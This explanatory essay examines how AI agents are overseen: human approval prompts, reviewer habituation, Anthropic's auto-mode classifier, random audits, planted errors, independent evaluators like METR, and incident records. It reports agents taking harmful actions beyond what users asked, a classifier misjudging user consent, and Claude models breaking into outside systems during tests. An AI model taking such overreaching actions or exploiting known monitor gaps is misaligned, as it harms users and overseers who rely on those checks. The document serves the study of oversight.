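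People who check an agent's work may still lack the skill to find its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

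### Whether reviewers stop paying attention

Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it many times. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

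Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified growth in trust as an explanation, because they think reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. The checking rule implies that such reviewers would inspect less closely, since a more reliable tool warrants less checking. Reviewers also use comments to ask for changes, so better code would attract fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality, and all four agents they compared received updates during the period.

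Anthropic avoided this difficulty by planting the error itself. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check. The published totals imply these results:

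| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following each person over time.

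These figures probably understate how well developers protect their own work. The testers were in an artificial workspace and had no stake in the code, so a missed command would not hurt them. Under the checking rule, they had little reason to read the prompts. The decline also fits both explanations for missing checks. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, but she may also be bored. Anthropic published the study to support replacing these prompts with the automated check in its own product.

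People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who approved every action stopped about 60% of these seven. They may have done better because unwanted actions were so common, or because 18 prompts are too few to wear anyone down. The tasks, such as sending messages and spending money, were also more familiar.

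Yan also let some participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This reduced the prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average, but these participants stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of what the agent proposed. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

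### Handing the approvals to an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, while a second AI model examines its other actions. The second model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. Its input includes the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

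The check blocked 89% of the commands in the tester study, and unlike the testers, it did no worse late in a session. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed. So if people kept reviewing every action as these testers did, they would add almost nothing to the check.

In an earlier test on real work at Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, though the agent can usually proceed another way. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

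Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the sessions.

A user who switches to the check no longer has to judge every command, but she has to decide how far to trust the check. Her own experience won't help much, because she can tell whether the check was right to block an action but may not notice a harmful action it allowed until the damage appears. Her position is much like that of the doctor who learns about her machine only from the patients she sends for biopsy. The main figures the user can consult come from the company that sells both the agent and the check.

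The error rate of one automated check is easier to measure than the attention of thousands of users, and the result is useful to all of them. But people may give the agent riskier work because they feel protected. By the tester study's figures, the check lets through 11% of dangerous commands and people let through 86%, so the agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before users were worse off.

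The figures compare the check with typical reviewers, not careful ones. Anthropic says auto mode is unsuitable as a direct replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and still recommends that people review changes to those systems themselves. A developer who reads every command may be safer with the prompts, but one who approves commands without reading them is probably better off with the check.

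### Random audits

An organisation can also let most decisions go ahead and have someone examine a random sample thoroughly. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions, 5% of them wrong, and an auditor who catches 80% of errors examines 50. Each decision she examines has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of revealing an error, so the probability that she finds at least one is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ = 0.87

On average she finds two of the tool's 50 errors, leaving 48, so the audit does little to protect the people those decisions affect. It can, however, warn the organisation when the error rate is high. If the rate rose to 20%, she would find eight errors on average and almost certainly at least one. If it were 1%, she would find none about two-thirds of the time.

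Audits can also give people a reason to check their own work. The bookkeeper's assistant skips a check that costs him $10 because it is worth only $4 to him. Each check has an 8% chance of finding an error. If the bookkeeper audits one entry in 20 and finds 80% of the errors there, a check lowers his chance of being caught by 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.32 percentage points. To make up the $6 difference, she would have to charge him $1,875 for every error she found, which he is unlikely to accept.

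She could instead require him to note which receipt he compared with each entry, and fine him when an audited entry has no genuine note. A fine of $120 would then be enough, because with a 5% chance of an audit, he would expect to lose $6 by skipping a check. This fine can be much smaller than a fine for errors because every skipped check is a violation, whereas most unchecked entries contain no error for the audit to find. But he might still glance at the receipt without taking it in.

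Yu and colleagues suggest auditing reviewers who approve a long run of AI-written code without objection. Such a run is more suspicious when the tool makes mistakes often. If 99% of its work is acceptable, there is a 61% chance that 50 pieces in a row are all acceptable. If 90% is acceptable, the chance is about 0.5%, and a reviewer who approves all 50 has almost certainly missed something.

### Planted test cases

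An organisation can test whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting deliberate errors. Airports do this with the officers who screen luggage. Software occasionally adds the image of a prohibited item to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the officer spots it, and then notifies the officer that it was a test.

Because the organisation knows where the planted errors are, it can measure the detection rate directly. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, an auditor would have to check about 400 decisions to come across 20 real errors, and would miss some of them. Planting 20 errors avoids that work, but the estimate is still rough. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 has a measured detection rate of 80%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

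Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. If a tool makes one error in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer could work for weeks without seeing one. If 20 planted errors are added to every 1,000 decisions, she sees an error about once every 49 decisions. If she gets feedback each time, she also learns what she tends to miss, which she may never learn from ordinary work.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers will catch errors that are too obvious and still miss subtle ones, and if the planted errors share a telltale feature, reviewers will learn to look for that instead. The organisation must also make sure that approving a planted error does no harm. Anthropic's study met this condition because only the text of the prompt was false. A company could run the same test on its own developers during ordinary work, where they do have a stake in the code,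 to find out how far the 13.6% figure applies to them.

### Saving review for actions that cannot be undone

Reviewers may stop more dangerous actions if they have fewer actions to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, treats human attention as limited and argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends her five. The tester study's figures show how this could happen. Suppose an agent attempts 500 actions, of which ten are dangerous and evenly spread. A reviewer who sees them all, and stops 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, will stop 0.6 on average. If a filter sends her only the 50 riskiest actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, she will stop 1.4 on average. She stops more than twice as many with a tenth of the prompts, but most of the dangerous actions still go ahead, so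 she also needs to check each prompt more closely.

She could find the time by reserving her approval for actions that nobody can reverse. In Anthropic's earlier records of agents that its customers had built, about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Reading 1,000 prompts for five seconds each takes 83 minutes. At that rate, about eight of the 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and spending five minutes on each of those, 60 times as long, would take 40 minutes. For the other actions, L is smaller because someone can undo the mistake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, recommends a similar division, in which low-risk actions proceed automatically, risky ones need approval and the agent may never take certain others.

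Approval has to come before the action, because a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message is too late (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026, *When Agents Act Unwatched*). Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records what an agent does, but only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop it, and only two made clear how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have controls that they haven't described in public.

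Someone also has to decide which actions belong on the list, and the agent will take any irreversible action left off it without asking anyone. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions by risk agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yan tested an AI model on 100 unfamiliar software tools, and it matched people's judgment of what each tool mainly does, such as deleting or sending, 90% of the time.

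Even a reversible mistake does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but only if she notices the loss before the backup expires. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents had done.

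## Checking a tool once for many users

When an organisation audits a tool it uses, the results would be useful to every other user, but it has little reason to spend money on their behalf. Suppose a test costs $4,000 and would save $3 per use for the bookkeeper who could not tell whether her new tool was 99% or 90% reliable. She would save only $600 over 200 uses, so she does not run the test. If 1,000 people use the tool as she does, the test would save them $600,000 in total, but none of them has a reason to pay for it alone.

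Users could split the cost of a test at $4 each. But it is hard to keep the result from people who did not pay, and one person's $4 will almost never determine whether the test goes ahead. Each user therefore does best to keep her $4 and wait for the others to pay, which economists call free riding. In Downs's theory, voters leave the study of politics to one another for the same reason.

A company could run the test and sell the results. At $50 a copy, 80 buyers would cover the cost of the test. But the results would be worth only $30 to someone with ten entries to process, so she would not buy them, although sharing them with her would cost the company nothing. Any buyer could also post the results online.

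The bookkeeper could instead learn which tool she has by checking her first 80 entries. That is much cheaper than running the test by herself, but it still leaves her about $336 worse off than someone who knew from the start. If 1,000 users each learned this way, they would lose up to $336,000 in total, compared with $4,000 for one shared test. A voter who can't recognise a wrong deadline can't learn this way. The shared test is worth less if users' work differs, because a tool that does well on one practice's expenses may do badly on another's.

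### What a developer's own claims can settle

The developer could easily pay for the test. Spread over 200,000 uses, it costs two cents a use, and developers already test their models before release. But the developer of a tool that is right 90% of the time also has a reason to advertise 99%, so a buyer learns little from the claim unless the developer would lose something by making it falsely.

A claim can also be poorly supported without being false. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative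 one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

The wording of a summary can mislead too. In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97, but they leave different impressions.

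Sometimes even the developer doesn't know about a problem. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised one of its risk ratings for the worse.

### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator can run a test once and publish the result for everyone. With ordinary access, it can measure how often a tool gives wrong answers, as in the study of chatbots and voting. It needs much more access to judge whether a model could do something dangerous, or whether the developer would notice if it did.

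METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information provided by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Even difficult tests may be too easy to measure the full extent of a model's abilities. METR (2026) gave the earlier Mythos 5 model 38 of its most difficult software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

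A deeper assessment takes months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees eleven weeks at Anthropic and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 1,100 hours, or $110,000 at $100 an hour, which is very little per person for a tool with millions of users. Getting access is harder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but a developer with more to hide has more reason to decline.

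METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, although it accepted free use of the models. Evaluators that charge often have to charge the company they evaluate, because users will not pay. Bond issuers, for example, pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a study published in 2013. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The researchers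 made all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. AI developers could pay into a similar fund without choosing their own evaluators.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds.

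Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

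The internal version also contained examples of Anthropic's monitoring for harmful behaviour by its models that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, even someone who had carefully read all 186 public pages would have trusted the monitoring too much. She can now lower her estimate, but she can't tell by how much because she hasn't seen the examples.

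The reason for METR's conclusion affects how long it will last. If the risk is low because safeguards work, the finding may also hold for a somewhat better model with the same safeguards, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough, the finding will stop holding as they improve. METR published its review on 20 October, but the models it covered dated from 15 July. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

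Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company commented. Still, a right of veto generally makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked harsher ones. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that, a few days before they published, Anthropic announced it was giving METR staff much the same access to its internal systems as its own employees have.

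Closer access may make an evaluator less independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

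The October review is some evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic despite these ties. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can report that the monitoring looks weak but can't make Anthropic improve it.

### Certificates

A certificate reduces an assessment to a yes or no, which suits buyers who don't read reviews. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do this assessment, called a conformity assessment, themselves. Some systems, including certain biometric ones, need an outside body, paid by the developer, to assess them. This body examines the technical documentation and can test the system. Its certificates last four or five years at most, and a developer who substantially modifies the system needs a new assessment.

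If regulators count few updates as substantial modifications, a certificate may describe a model that nobody uses any more. If they count nearly all updates, developers will have to pay for a new assessment every few weeks.

Even a current certificate shows only that a system met certain written requirements, so the bookkeeper cannot learn from it how often the tool misclassifies her clients' expenses. Someone also has to write requirements that can be tested conclusively, which the European standards bodies have barely begun to do.

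Certification may be premature for the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should for now spend less effort on verifying such claims and more on investigating open questions and publishing what they find.

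### Incident records

A tester can try only the cases she thinks of, so records of failures in use are a valuable supplement. Volunteers or regulators sometimes keep these records, but for many failures only the developer has the logs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a developer can miss problems with its own tool. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems because a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's involvement thus helped to uncover an incident before METR had evaluated the transcripts. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts,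 had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

The developer also chooses how to describe an incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints against Anthropic, including one about a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic attributed the break-ins to the misconfiguration and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

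Working out an error rate from a list of incidents requires knowing how often people used the tool. Charlotin's database holds more than 2,300 court decisions about invented material, but nobody has counted the filings prepared with AI. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will also report more incidents than one that barely looks, so a buyer who compares the totals may choose the less careful company.

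### Liability

If developers had to compensate users for errors, they would have a direct reason to test. Suppose 1,000 users of the 90% tool accept all 200,000 of their entries unchecked. The tool makes 20,000 errors at $200 each, so the users lose $4 million. A developer liable for a quarter of that would owe $1 million. It would spend $4,000 to learn the error rate, and much more to lower it.

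But users would probably never claim most of that $1 million. A user has to notice the error, trace it to the tool and decide that $50 is worth pursuing. If users claim for only one error in 100, the developer owes $10,000, which still justifies paying for the test but not for much improvement to the tool. Carson and colleagues point out that AI companies market their products as authoritative while legally disclaiming responsibility for failures. Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for faults or publishing them, because a record of known faults helps the next person who sues.

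Compensation also affects users' checking. With the 90% tool, a check is worth $16 to the bookkeeper and costs her $10. If the developer reimburses half of each loss, a check is worth only $8 to her, and she stops checking. Courts could compensate only users who had taken reasonable care, but they would then have to decide how much checking was reasonable.

### Who checks the evaluator

If everyone trusts an evaluator, few people have a reason to check its work. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a similar problem in financial markets. If share prices reflected everything that informed traders knew, nobody could profit by paying for information, so nobody would gather it and prices could not reflect it. Prices therefore have to stay imperfect enough for the people who do the research to profit from it.

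Suppose an evaluator tests the bookkeeper's tool and announces that it is 99% reliable, and all 1,000 users stop checking. If the tool is really 90% reliable, they lose $20 an entry instead of $14, or $1.2 million more in total. A second $4,000 test that established the tool's true reliability would be worthwhile for the group if the chance that the first was wrong were more than about 1 in 300. But a single user would not pay for the second test, however much she doubted the first, because it would save her at most about $700.

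Unlike a trader, who can make money from spotting a mistaken price, a user who spots a mistaken evaluation mostly just protects herself. A rival developer might gain more by exposing a lenient evaluator, though the rival's motives would be suspect.

Cotra proposes making evaluators easier to check. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can judge their reasoning for themselves, though they still have to trust that the evaluators are not lying about what they saw. Companies would then find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. A few people reading the published work carefully may be enough to protect everyone else.

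Checking a tool once for many users works badly when the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out of the eleven-week visit, states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would have been especially useful.

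### Human checking as the scarce input

A shared test saves expert time as well as money. If 1,000 bookkeepers each hired an expert to work out the correct answers to 80 entries, experts would work through 80,000 entries instead of 80.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the human capacity to check is becoming the scarce input in the economy. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result cannot fall as fast because it depends on human time and experience, so AI agents can do a growing amount of work that people cannot afford to check. Companies have a reason to automate this work anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk.

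They also expect fewer people to be able to check. Experts learn to recognise errors partly by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, mentions research in which employment among younger workers in roles exposed to AI fell by around 16%. That fall is consistent with the argument, but it does not show how many fewer experts there will be later.

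Companies could use AI to check AI. Anthropic's risk report, for example, includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because similar systems may miss the same errors. But people can also miss the errors a machine misses. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, testers were less likely to stop the dangerous commands that the automated check allowed than those it blocked. The risk of shared errors is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer human checkers.

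The effort of human checking is also less fixed than the argument implies, because good design can reduce it for some tasks, as the highlighted paths did in the maze studies.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification tools and reliable reference data as public goods, and to make companies liable for rare but very large losses. For the bookkeeper, the reference data could be a set of entries that experts have already classified correctly. Each update to her tool makes earlier test results out of date, but the correct classifications stay the same, so an evaluator could reuse the entries to test each new version at little extra cost. The evaluator would have to keep the entries out of the models' training data.
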